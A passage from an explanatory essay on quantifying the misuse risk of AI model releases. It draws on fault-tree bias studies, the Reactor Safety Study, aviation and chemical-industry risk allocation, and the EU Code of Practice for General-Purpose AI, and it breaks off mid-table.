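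Analysts can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have missed by asking two teams to list scenarios separately. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, its 30 imply a total of 60. The two teams have listed 50 between them, so about ten are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But two teams of security specialists would probably both think of the well-known attacks and miss the same obscure ones, which would make 60 too low. The method also doesn't show how much harm the missing scenarios would do.

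### Losses too rare to appear in the records

Even a complete list of scenarios can leave out harm if the analysts underestimate the average damage in each one. This is likely when a few enormous losses make up much of the average. Such losses sometimes follow a power law, in which

P(loss greater than x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α controls how quickly large losses become rare.

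Suppose each successful attack costs at least $100,000 and α is 1.2. The average loss is then $600,000, and about 32% of that average comes from the costliest 0.1% of attacks, each of which costs more than $30 million. Analysts who study 500 past attacks have a 61% chance of finding none of these. If they find none, their estimate of the average will typically be around $410,000, and they could not tell from their data that they had missed about a third of the expected harm.

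If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Real losses can't exceed everything people own, so an analyst would cap them, and the total would depend heavily on the cap.

Modelling extreme losses separately, as Murray and colleagues recommend, is also difficult, because for the most extreme AI-enabled attacks it means estimating the frequency of events that have never happened.

### How people judge what is missing

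An analyst who can't calculate coverage could ask experts to judge it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people do this with a more familiar problem, a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The one in the study had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

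Some participants saw a tree with three branches removed. The causes on those branches belonged under "all other problems", so the share for that category should have grown to include them. The table compares the share these participants gave "all other problems" with the share that people who saw the full tree gave to the same causes.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
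|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 23% | 61% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, did better than the students but moved only about two fifths of the missing share to "all other problems". Participants had even been warned in the instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover everything.

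These results can be read as estimates of coverage. Mechanics who saw the shorter tree attributed 78% of failures to its three remaining branches, while those who saw the full tree attributed 56% to the same three. If the developer's experts judged its coverage to be 78%, they would estimate a total of $96 million, which is within the limit. If coverage were really 56%, the total would be $134 million.

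The experiment compared people's answers with each other, not with repair records. It therefore shows that judgements depend on the diagram, but not which judgements were right. People who saw the full tree may also have assigned too small a share to causes it left out, in which case the true gap would be larger.

A second study found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This affects SaferAI's idea of asking experts for the total directly and using the answer to correct its formula. Experts who have just spent weeks on one ransomware scenario may give a low figure for everything else. It would be safer to ask them for the total first, or to ask different experts.

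Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that unclear categories could add to it. A general warning that the list is incomplete is therefore unlikely to help experts much. They need to spend time thinking of particular scenarios it omits.

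### Why a longer list can give too high a total

Naming more possibilities can create the opposite error. Tversky and Koehler explain why in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. When people judge how likely a hypothesis H is compared with an alternative A, they weigh the evidence that comes to mind for each:

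judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here *s* is the strength of the evidence, or support. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually judge the longer description more likely because it brings more examples to mind.

Suppose an expert is asked how likely criminals are to use a new AI model in a major attack next year. The support is 1 for an attack and 9 for no attack, so the expert says 10%. If the question mentions banks, hospitals and power companies, more examples come to mind and the support for an attack rises to 1.6. The expert now says 15%, without having learned anything new.

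The effect also appears when people judge each possibility separately. Their answers tend to add up to more than the probability they give for the whole. If SaferAI asked experts directly how likely each of its nine attacks was and added the answers, the sum could overstate the risk from those nine while still leaving out many other attacks. The developer can't assume that the overestimate and the omissions cancel out.

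Within an attack, the ransomware model has six steps where the attackers might fail. If experts judge those failures separately, support theory suggests that they will overestimate the overall chance of failure and so underestimate the chance of a successful attack. SaferAI's method could therefore exaggerate the number of ways things can go wrong while underestimating the probability of each. Nobody has measured either effect in SaferAI's models.

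Tversky and Koehler found that the bias was weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. Analysts could therefore ask how many out of 1,000 similar companies would suffer an attack, rather than how likely a single company is to suffer one. This would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because participants in the car experiment made the error even though they were estimating frequencies.

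An expert's direct estimate of the total and a sum of detailed estimates could both be too low if nobody has thought of the most harmful scenario. The true total therefore doesn't necessarily lie between a low direct estimate and a higher sum.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Nuclear engineers faced all of these problems when they first tried to calculate a total. In March 1972, Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the US Atomic Energy Commission, to discuss estimating the risk of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed using fault trees, computers and data from operating plants to calculate the probabilities of a huge number of chains of failures and combine them. Hanauer agreed, but wondered whether they dared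 attempt it before they really knew how.

The result was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. It is the source of the early risk curves mentioned at the start. Critics objected to its contents and to the handling of comments on the draft. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the subject, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the executive summary. The NRC responded in July 1977 by setting up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

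Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates because of inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty through the calculation. They could not say how much wider the ranges should have been. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think the study had either overstated or understated the risk itself. The group also found the peer review inadequate and the executive summary a poor description of the full report.

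Slovic and colleagues thought the ranges were too narrow partly because the study had obtained them using a procedure that makes people overconfident in experiments. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it between 20% and 50% of the time. Specialists can do badly too. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

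Even some people who thought reactors were safer than the study implied agreed with the Lewis group that it understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the group's findings with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the US electricity industry's research body. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than four times too low. But it also found that the study's ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13.

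If the developer's $75 million estimate were that uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from $6 million to $300 million, and the developer would have little idea whether it was within its limit.

The NRC (1979) responded on 18 January that year and disowned the study's executive summary. According to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC also said that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk. The NRC therefore rejected the total. The Lewis group had praised the method, and the NRC published a handbook on fault trees two years later.

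By then, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about ten weeks after the NRC's statement, had changed opinions about the study. The study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident developed from such events. Poor training and a badly designed control room led the operators to misdiagnose the reactor's problems repeatedly. The accident supported the study's findings about the sources of risk, but it could not show whether the total was right, because one accident is weak evidence of how often accidents happen.

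### Adding a margin from past failures

If engineers have analysed many similar systems, they can compare their predictions with what happened and correct the next one. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, although engineers usually did not calculate a probability of failure. Suppose they had, and typically arrived at one in 3,000. The next time they got that answer, they could multiply it by ten.

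This margin allows for missing scenarios, missing routes and careless arithmetic without anyone having to identify them. It is also another way to estimate coverage. If dams fail ten times as often as predicted, the predictions cover a tenth of the risk. The margin for a new type of dam should probably be larger, because engineers have had less time to find and correct its weaknesses.

The method needs a record of both predictions and failures. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment only after Three Mile Island. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), NASA relied on qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger showed that it needed numerical estimates. Both started collecting numerical predictions late, but could then test those predictions on equipment that changed little for years.

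AI developers have neither the incident record nor the stable technology needed to estimate a margin for omitted scenarios. Murray and colleagues say that there are too few reports of AI incidents to support a robust quantitative analysis, and that existing reports may not reveal much about how a new model will behave. A margin based on the models of 2025 could be badly wrong for later models.

Without a record, the developer would have to choose the margin by judgement, and that choice could determine whether the total is within the limit. Multiplying $75 million by 1.2 gives $90 million, which is within the limit, but multiplying it by 1.5 gives $112.5 million, which is over it.

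Murray and colleagues point out that a lack of attacks can also be evidence. Few people have used biological weapons in recent years, which sets an upper bound on the baseline risk, but that bound may be loose. If 30 years pass without a certain kind of attack, its annual probability could still be nearly 10%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in 30 years. For an attack that killed 100,000 people, that would allow almost 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those 30 years would also be weak evidence about a world in which attackers have a capable AI model to help them.

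Developers could start building a record now by publishing their estimate of the harm from each scenario and checking it later. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and national statistics show no change, Murray and colleagues would treat this as strong evidence against the model. Smaller errors would be harder to detect, and learning the typical margin would take many scenarios and several years.

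### When the analysis itself is wrong

A margin corrects for mistakes that analysts usually make. An analysis could also contain a single serious mistake, such as a faulty assumption that affects every scenario. The rules of probability give a way to include this. If A means that the analysis is sound, the chance of a harmful event X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis gives a one-in-a-million chance that a release will lead to a catastrophe, but the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The case where the analysis is sound contributes 0.99 in a million and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, so the overall chance is about 11 in a million. More than 90% of that comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

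More detailed modelling would not help much here. Even if it cut the original estimate to one in ten million, the overall chance would still be about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a serious flaw, perhaps by paying a second team to repeat the analysis, would cut the overall chance to about 6 in a million.

The correction matters less for more likely events. If the analysis gave a 10% chance of a major fraud, a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed could raise the overall figure to at most 10.9%. A possible flaw therefore matters most for rare catastrophes, which also have the fewest past events to test the analysis against.

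Experience can change how likely an analysis seems to be sound. In another invented example, a nuclear regulator's analysis predicts one serious accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is flawed and the true rate is one in 500. A serious accident then happens within the first 500 years of operation, counting all reactors together. The chance of this was about 5% if the analysis was sound and 63% if it was flawed. The probability of a flaw therefore rises from 10% to 59%.

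The two extra numbers in the formula are hard to estimate. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some reason to be cautious about very small probabilities of error. Participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. A developer that claims to be 99.9% sure of its analysis needs a good reason, even though the participants were not professional risk analysts checking each other's work.

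The developer in the example has already raised the expected harm of its three scenarios from $75 million to $97.5 million, to account for a 10% chance that testers missed an important capability. If those scenarios cover three quarters of the risk, and a missed capability would raise the rest in the same proportion, the total is $130 million. That is $30 million above the limit, although the original $75 million was $25 million below it.

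The 10% and the three quarters are both guesses. A developer that doesn't trust its guesses can instead publish the condition for an acceptable release, which is that everything it left out adds no more than $25 million in total. It can then pay outsiders to look for a counterexample. One credible scenario that adds $30 million would put the release over the limit unless something else the developer left out reduces harm. If the outsiders find nothing, how strongly that supports the condition depends on how long they looked and whether they had access to the model.

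## Setting a limit for the total and for each scenario

Touzet and colleagues sketch one way to govern AI with risk models. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance fixed in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of that tolerance to policymakers. Policymakers would also have to decide how to compare a fixed limit with an uncertain estimate, and that decision can matter more than the level itself.

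### Which figure has to stay below the limit

Suppose for now that the developer's three scenarios cover all the harm and that its tests missed nothing. The release adds $75 million in expected annual harm, and the limit is $100 million. But the $75 million is the mean of a wide range of possible values. If the three estimates are too high or too low together, the total has the same lopsided distribution as each of them (a lognormal with a sigma of 1.5). The true expected harm then has a 17% chance of being above $100 million and a 5% chance of being above $287 million.

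Whether the release passes depends on the rule. The last column of the table gives the largest mean each rule allows for a release whose harm is equally uncertain.

| The release is allowed if… | Figure to compare with $100 million | Result | Largest mean that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| the developer is 95% sure that the harm is within the limit | $287 million | Fails | $26 million |
| the developer is 90% sure that the harm is within the limit | $167 million | Fails | $45 million |
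| the mean is within the limit | $75 million | Passes | $100 million |
| the harm is more likely than not to be within the limit | $24 million | Passes | $308 million |
| nobody can be 90% sure that the harm is over the limit | $3.6 million | Passes | $2.1 billion |

The same $100 million limit is about 80 times stricter under the first rule than under the last. A regulator could adopt the last rule without noticing. Murray and colleagues say their models can produce, for example, a statement that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence. A regulator that waited for such a statement before stopping a release would take on the burden of proof, which the first rule places on the developer.

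A practical advantage of the mean is that it can be added across scenarios, while percentiles generally can't. A limit on the mean also works well for someone who makes many separate decisions. If a regulator approved 100 unrelated releases like this one, about 17 would exceed $100 million, but the average would probably be close to $75 million. The average might not be close to $75 million if all 100 estimates relied on the same flawed test.

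A limit on a high percentile gives developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose two releases each have a mean of $45 million. If one developer has studied the risk enough to reduce sigma to 0.5, its release has a 95th percentile of $90 million and passes. The other release still has a sigma of 1.5 and a 95th percentile of $172 million, so it fails. But a developer can also get a narrower range by being overconfident. Simulated experts already tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so a regulator using this rule would have to check the ranges as carefully as the best guesses.

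The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean estimates of risk with a safety goal it adopted in 1986. Under that goal, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living near the plant should be no more than 0.1% of that person's total risk of dying in other accidents. In practice, the NRC often uses figures that are easier to calculate. For example, its guidance on changes to a plant's licence relies on the frequency of damage to the reactor core and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

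The same guidance also requires a plant's operator to show that the change keeps a reasonable balance among the plant's layers of defence, and the operator can't rely only on the results of the risk assessment to show this. The guidance requires this because some failures are unknown and unforeseen. A limit on the mean is easier to accept when a separate requirement deals with what the calculation may have missed.

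For the chemical industry, by contrast, *Issues in Developing and Using Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Baybutt, 2013) recommends calculating the full distribution of the risk and comparing a high percentile with the limit. Baybutt prefers this to making cautious assumptions throughout the analysis, because nobody knows how cautious those assumptions make the result. He estimates that calculated accident frequencies are uncertain by a factor of 10 and consequences by a factor of 2, and that the modelling adds another factor of 10, for a combined factor of at least 200.

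That uncertainty is large compared with the gap between the limits. For workers, Baybutt puts clearly intolerable risk at one death per 1,000 people a year and broadly acceptable risk at one per million, a factor of 1,000 apart. For the public, the two limits are only a factor of 100 apart, so an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 200 could fall on either side of that range.

The limit also needs a specified period. NRC (1998) points out that the nuclear goals use annual averages, although the risk can be much higher while a plant is in a temporary configuration. It suggests that a separate goal might be appropriate for such periods. AI releases could have the same problem. Suppose a new model adds harm at a rate of $300 million a year for two months, until companies have fixed the flaws it can find, and $40 million a year after that. The first year's harm is about $83 million, which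 is within the limit, but the rate of harm in the first two months is three times what the limit permits.

### How aviation divided a limit by 100

Once policymakers have chosen a statistic, they could avoid calculating a total by dividing the limit among the scenarios. Aviation did this in the 1960s, which led to the rule that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the history in an appendix to its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

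The calculation comes from the British aviation authority's work on Concorde. The authority put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight-hour and estimated that roughly 10% of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All dangerous system failures together should therefore happen less than once in ten million flight-hours.

At first, the Concorde standard put a number only on that combined figure. But the authority found that analysing every hazard to show that the total was low enough was, as the FAA puts it, "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

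(1 / 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

If the assumption is right, the total will stay within its limit as long as each failure meets its own, so nobody has to add the risks up. An engineer working on the brakes can show that brake failure meets its limit without knowing anything about the rudder.

If an aircraft has 500 such failures and each is exactly at its limit, catastrophic failures happen once in two million flight-hours, five times more often than intended. If it has only 20, the rule is five times stricter than it needs to be. The manufacturer would pass or fail on the same evidence in both cases, because the rule doesn't require counting the failures. Most failures are probably well below their limits, which leaves some room for a wrong count. For example, 500 failures that average a tenth of the limit would use only half of the combined allowance.

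The FAA also allows some rounding. A calculated frequency up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all 100 failures had a frequency three times the limit, the total would be three times the original figure.

At a rate this low, each kind of failure can sound impossible even when the total is high enough to expect accidents. The FAA describes a failure at this level as one that it does not anticipate during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Suppose a successful type flies 100 million hours across all its aircraft. A failure that happens once in a billion hours would be expected 0.1 times, but 100 different kinds of failure, each at that rate, would be expected to cause ten accidents.

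The rule seems to work anyway. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde numbers because experience in service has shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. It adds that the numbers are not goals or expectations for accident rates. The case for one in a billion therefore now depends much more on decades of flying than on whether 100 was a good guess.

The rule also sets fixed requirements alongside the numerical limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, with a few exceptions such as physically implausible failures. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also look for events such as fires and burst tyres that could disable several supposedly independent systems. Touzet and colleagues found this mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they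 reviewed, and they recommend it for AI. But they warn that the fixed requirements are hard to copy because developers can't explain the workings of today's AI models well enough to guarantee what the models will do.

An AI developer could copy this division. If it assumed that its release affects no more than 100 scenarios, it could allow each $1 million a year. But unlike in aviation, nobody has decades of releases to show that this works, and the right number of scenarios for one model may be wrong for the next. Aviation is about to face a mild version of the second problem. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion rate to some electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. The assumption of 100 failures was about large airliners, and these aircraft may have many more or many fewer.

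### Dividing the limit for a chemical plant

Chemical companies often analyse one accident scenario at a time and need to know whether each is acceptable. Primatech's *Allocation of Risk Tolerance Criteria*, a technical note from a US process-safety consultancy, says that analysts can't choose a limit for a single scenario directly. Only a limit for the whole plant is meaningful, so they have to derive the scenario limits from it.

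For the risk to any one person, an analyst estimates the largest number of scenarios that could kill that person and divides the plant's limit by that number. In an example from Primatech, 1,000 scenarios could kill somebody at the plant, but no more than 100 could kill the same person, so the right number to divide by is 100. If the plant's limit is one death per 1,000 workers a year, each scenario may contribute up to one death per 100,000 workers a year. Dividing by 1,000 would make every scenario limit ten times stricter than necessary.

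The scenarios are hard to count. The count has to include accidents that start in other parts of the site and accidents that would kill many people, because the worker could be one of them. Baybutt, who works for Primatech, calls such counts "guesstimates". Baybutt (2014) adds in *Allocation of risk tolerance criteria* that dividing the limit introduces uncertainty into it. If there could be anywhere from 30 to 300 scenarios, the limit for each could vary by a factor of ten, even before anyone estimates the risk of any accident.

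Risks outside the analysis may already use up part of the limit. Baybutt describes a plant where the limit is one death per 1,000 workers a year, and ordinary accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions already cause 0.9. If the analysis covers only fires, explosions and toxic releases, those can cause no more than the remaining 0.1. Dividing that among 100 scenarios gives each a limit of one death per million workers a year, instead of one per 100,000. An AI developer would face the same problem if it compared a limit on all harm from misuse with the harm from cyberattacks alone.

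Analysts also have to lower the limit to allow for harm they don't count. Baybutt suggests treating ten injuries as equivalent to one death. The 2001 explosion in Toulouse killed 29 people and injured 2,500, and on this scale the injuries were equivalent to another 250 deaths. The accident was therefore nearly ten times as serious as the deaths alone imply, and a limit expressed only in deaths would leave out most of the harm.

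Limits on large accidents are even harder to divide. Companies and regulators often express them as a curve, like Kaplan and Garrick's risk curves, that shows how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people. But a scenario usually has one estimated number of deaths. Suppose the limit is 0.01/N a year for accidents that kill N people or more. Accidents with at least ten deaths may happen once in 1,000 years, but that allowance also has to cover accidents with 11, 50 and 500 deaths. The share for accidents with exactly ten deaths is 0.01/10 − 0.01/11, or about once in 11,000 years. Comparing a single ten-death scenario with the once-in-1,000-years figure would therefore allow it 11 times the share meant for all ten-death scenarios together.

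Baybutt does not think a limit for the whole plant is enough either, because a plant can meet it while the people in one building bear most of the risk. He recommends calculating the total and dividing the allowed risk across the site, particularly among the people exposed. An AI release could likewise stay within the $100 million limit while nearly all the harm fell on a few hundred small hospitals.

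### Scenarios that all pass while the total fails

A developer that doesn't derive its scenario limits from its total limit could easily exceed the total limit. Suppose the developer in the invented example limits each scenario to $50 million a year. Its three scenarios, at $40 million, $25 million and $10 million, all pass. Its analysts then model two more, at $20 million each, which also pass. The total is now $115 million, which is over the $100 million limit even though every scenario passed its own check.

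Baybutt lists a more basic version of this mistake, in which companies apply the limit for the whole plant to each scenario and so underestimate the risk. In the example, this would allow five scenarios to add $100 million each.

One correction is to make the scenario limits add up to the $100 million limit for the total. With five scenarios and equal shares, each may add up to $20 million. This rules out an excessive total as long as there are only five scenarios, but it can also reject an acceptable one. In the original version with three scenarios, each share is about $33 million, so ransomware fails at $40 million even though the total is only $75 million.

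Unequal shares would help if the developer knew in advance which scenarios would need more. It could give ransomware $50 million, payment fraud $30 million and data theft $20 million, and all three would pass. If it chose these shares after seeing the estimates, they would add nothing to comparing the sum with $100 million. If it chose them beforehand, it would have to explain why ransomware should get half of the total. Shares chosen beforehand will sometimes be wrong, and the developer then has to decide whether one scenario may use part of another's share. If that is always allowed, the total is the only real limit.

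### Splitting a scenario to make it pass

Whether a scenario meets its limit also depends on how the analysts divide the scenarios. Suppose the limit is $30 million for each scenario. The $40 million ransomware scenario exceeds it. If the analysts split that scenario into attacks on manufacturers, which add $22 million, and attacks on all other mid-sized companies, which add $18 million, both meet the limit, even though the AI model, the criminals and their victims are the same.

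Dividing a scenario doesn't change the total, since $22 million and $18 million still add up to $40 million. A limit for each scenario that shrinks in proportion to the number of scenarios also works, but only if somebody recounts them after every division. If the developer had divided $100 million equally among the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that SaferAI started from, each could add only about $179,000 a year.

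Risk matrices, which rate each scenario by its bands of likelihood and severity, have the same weakness. Suppose a matrix rates a severe attack as unacceptable if it has more than a 10% chance of happening in a year. A scenario with a 12% chance fails. If analysts split it into two versions, with chances of 7% and 5%, both drop into the band below, and the matrix gives no rating for their combined risk. Any method that sorts scenarios into bands has this problem unless someone also adds up the risks.

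The same trick could in principle work on aviation's limits. A catastrophic failure that happens four times in a billion flight-hours is over the limit even after rounding, but two failures that each happen twice in a billion hours could both be acceptable. This is difficult in practice because engineers define a failure by what happens to the aircraft, such as losing a vital function, and use a fault tree to combine all the causes that could lead to it. Finding another cause raises the estimate for that failure rather than creating a new one with its own limit.

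AI developers could define their scenarios by outcome in the same way. "Mid-sized companies lose access to their own files" would be one scenario, however the criminals got in. But this would make the scenarios broader, and experts find narrow ones easier to estimate. Even a team that divides scenarios honestly, to get better estimates, makes each one smaller and therefore more likely to stay under a fixed ceiling. Baybutt (2014) says that one difficulty in dividing a plant's limit is defining scenarios uniquely and equivalently. A scenario that covers a single kind of pipe is not equivalent to one that covers a whole storage area, so giving them the same limit makes little sense.

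The developer could keep narrow scenarios for the estimates and use broader ones for the limits. It would then add the $22 million and the $18 million before comparing the sum with a limit. That solves the problem within ransomware, but someone still has to decide how broad the categories should be. Only a limit on the total risk can't be avoided by dividing the risk into smaller categories.

### Acceptable separately but not together

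The problem can also arise across separate decisions. Suppose a government forbids any release that has more than a 5% chance of leading to a mass-casualty attack. A developer has two models ready, each with an independent 4% chance of leading to such an attack. The rule allows the developer to release either one, but if it releases both, the chance of at least one attack is 7.8%. The rule forbids this if the two models count as one release and allows it if they count as two, although the danger is the same.

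The developer can't avoid this by choosing a limit other than 5%, because for almost any fixed limit, two acts can each fall just below it and together exceed it. Moral philosophers face the same problem with rules against killing the innocent. Such a rule can't forbid every act with any chance of killing someone, because that would forbid driving. But if it forbids only acts above a certain level of risk, a series of permitted acts can add up to a risk that it would forbid in a single act.

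One defense of the rule is that it protects people individually. If one release endangers only people in Brazil and the other only people in Japan, nobody's risk exceeds 4%, so nobody can complain that the developer has imposed more than the permitted risk on them. Process safety engineers already take this approach when they divide the risk tolerance by the 100 scenarios that could kill a particular person and ignore the other 900.

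This defence is much weaker when the same people face both risks. Most internet users, for example, could be victims of fraud whichever model the criminals used. A low risk to each person can also add up to a great deal of harm if enough people are exposed. An annual risk of death of one in a million, imposed on 500 million people, means 500 expected deaths a year. For this reason, Primatech says that companies need limits on group risk as well as individual risk.

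A more radical answer is to drop the fixed limit and weigh each release's expected harm against its benefits. If two releases each add $75 million of harm and $200 million of benefits, releasing both adds $150 million of harm and $400 million of benefits. Two releases that are worthwhile separately are therefore also worthwhile together, provided that neither changes the effects of the other. This avoids the contradiction, and it is close to Kaplan and Garrick's view that no risk is acceptable in isolation. But it requires an estimate of the benefits, which the developer is likely to exaggerate. It also no longer rules anything out in advance, so enough expected profit could justify any level of risk to other people.

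The remaining option is to apply the limit to several acts together, which means deciding which ones to include. They could be the developer's releases this year or all releases by all developers. The FAA, for example, aims to prevent catastrophic failures across all large passenger aircraft covered by the rule. But it assesses one application at a time, so in practice it asks each manufacturer to show that the failure won't happen on the type it wants to sell. If each type flies the same number of hours, ten types that pass will together have ten times the expected failures of one.

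That may be acceptable for aircraft, because ten types also carry about ten times as many passengers, and each passenger is no worse off. AI misuse is different, since every new model can add to the risk for the same potential victims. A new model's limit could therefore account for existing risk, as in Baybutt's plant, where everyday accidents had already used nine tenths of the limit. If a government would tolerate $1 billion a year of added harm from all AI models, and existing ones already add $900 million, the next developer's limit would be $100 million.

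Someone would have to divide a shared limit among developers. The first developers to apply could use all of it, even if later models were safer or more useful. A regulator could hold some back or let developers trade their shares. Either way, no developer could work out its own limit without information about the others.

### From a general limit to one modelled scenario

Murray and colleagues suggest a way for a developer to use a limit on total risk without modelling everything. It would choose a small set of representative scenarios and then, for each one:

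1. work out how the scenario relates to the broader category it represents;
2. translate the general limit into a limit for that scenario;
3. find out how effective the safeguards must be to stay below it;
4. measure how effective they are and compare the two.

They describe these steps in one sentence and give no example, but the invented release can illustrate them. Suppose again that attacks on mid-sized companies account for a quarter of the harm that the release adds through ransomware, and that the developer allots $60 million of the $100 million limit to ransomware as a whole. The limit for the modelled scenario is then a quarter of $60 million, or $15 million. The analysts estimated $40 million of harm from this scenario without safeguards, so the safeguards must prevent at least 62.5% of it.

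The developer then tests its safeguards and finds that they block 80% of requests for help with ransomware. This may prevent less than 80% of the harm, because some criminals will rephrase their requests until one works. An 80% cut in harm would be enough, but if the harm falls by only half, to $20 million, the release is still over its $15 million limit.

The method turns a vague question about total risk into a specific one about a safeguard, which the developer can test before release. It also shows how much the safeguard needs to improve. But each step depends on quantities that are at least as hard to estimate as the scenario. If mid-sized companies account for an eighth of the added ransomware harm rather than a quarter, the developer could meet the $15 million limit and still allow $120 million in added harm from ransomware alone.

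The proportions also have to stay the same after the developer adds safeguards. Suppose better safeguards cut the harm to mid-sized companies from $40 million to $15 million, exactly as required. If they work equally well against all ransomware, the harm from the whole category falls from $160 million to $60 million. But if they work only against the modelled attack, it falls only to $135 million. The modelled scenario would then account for a ninth of the harm instead of a quarter, and the limit calculated from the old proportion would be much too high. Safeguards are likely to be this narrow if developers know which scenarios a regulator will check. A regulator could keep some scenarios secret or change them for each release, but that would make the limits harder to plan for.

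If ransomware is given $60 million of the $100 million limit, $40 million remains for all other harm. The modelled payment fraud and data theft scenarios already total $35 million. Unless safeguards reduce those too, only $5 million is left for everything else, including the rest of the broader categories those two scenarios represent. Murray and colleagues' condition that the models cover enough of the possible risks therefore still applies after the limit is translated, because the developer can't decide what share to give ransomware without some idea of how much harm lies outside the modelled scenarios.

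## How AI developers and regulators judge risk without a total

Under their published policies, AI developers usually judge a few broad kinds of risk separately, mainly by testing what the model can do, and leave the final decision on a release to senior managers. They don't add the risks up. The EU's rules for the most advanced models allow much the same approach but also require a conclusion about the overall risk.

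### What the EU code requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter's obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text.

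A company that signs has to complete four steps before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the "systemic risks" (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

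For each risk, the company writes scenarios and chooses how many and how detailed they are, as long as the choice is "appropriate". It also has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but not necessarily in numbers. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros.

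For each of the four listed risks, the company must then set measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may add risk estimates to a tier's definition, but doesn't have to. So although the company must take its estimate of harm into account, its limit can be a capability threshold.

The code requires a company to show that each risk is acceptable and that "the overall systemic risk" is too. The company does this by applying its criteria to each risk, with a safety margin. The part of the code on accepting risk gives no method for reaching the overall finding from the separate ones, so each company has to describe and justify its own method.

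The code doesn't specify the size of the safety margin either. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, but AI developers don't yet have a record of this.

The company must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the developer in the invented example, one such condition would be harm outside its three scenarios exceeding the remaining $25 million a year.

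### An invented release under the code

Suppose this developer signs the code. Its three scenarios (ransomware, payment fraud and data theft) all fall under cyberattacks, one of the four listed risks. It assesses the other three risks in words, and its findings look like this.

| Risk | Estimate of harm | Has the model reached the next capability tier? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
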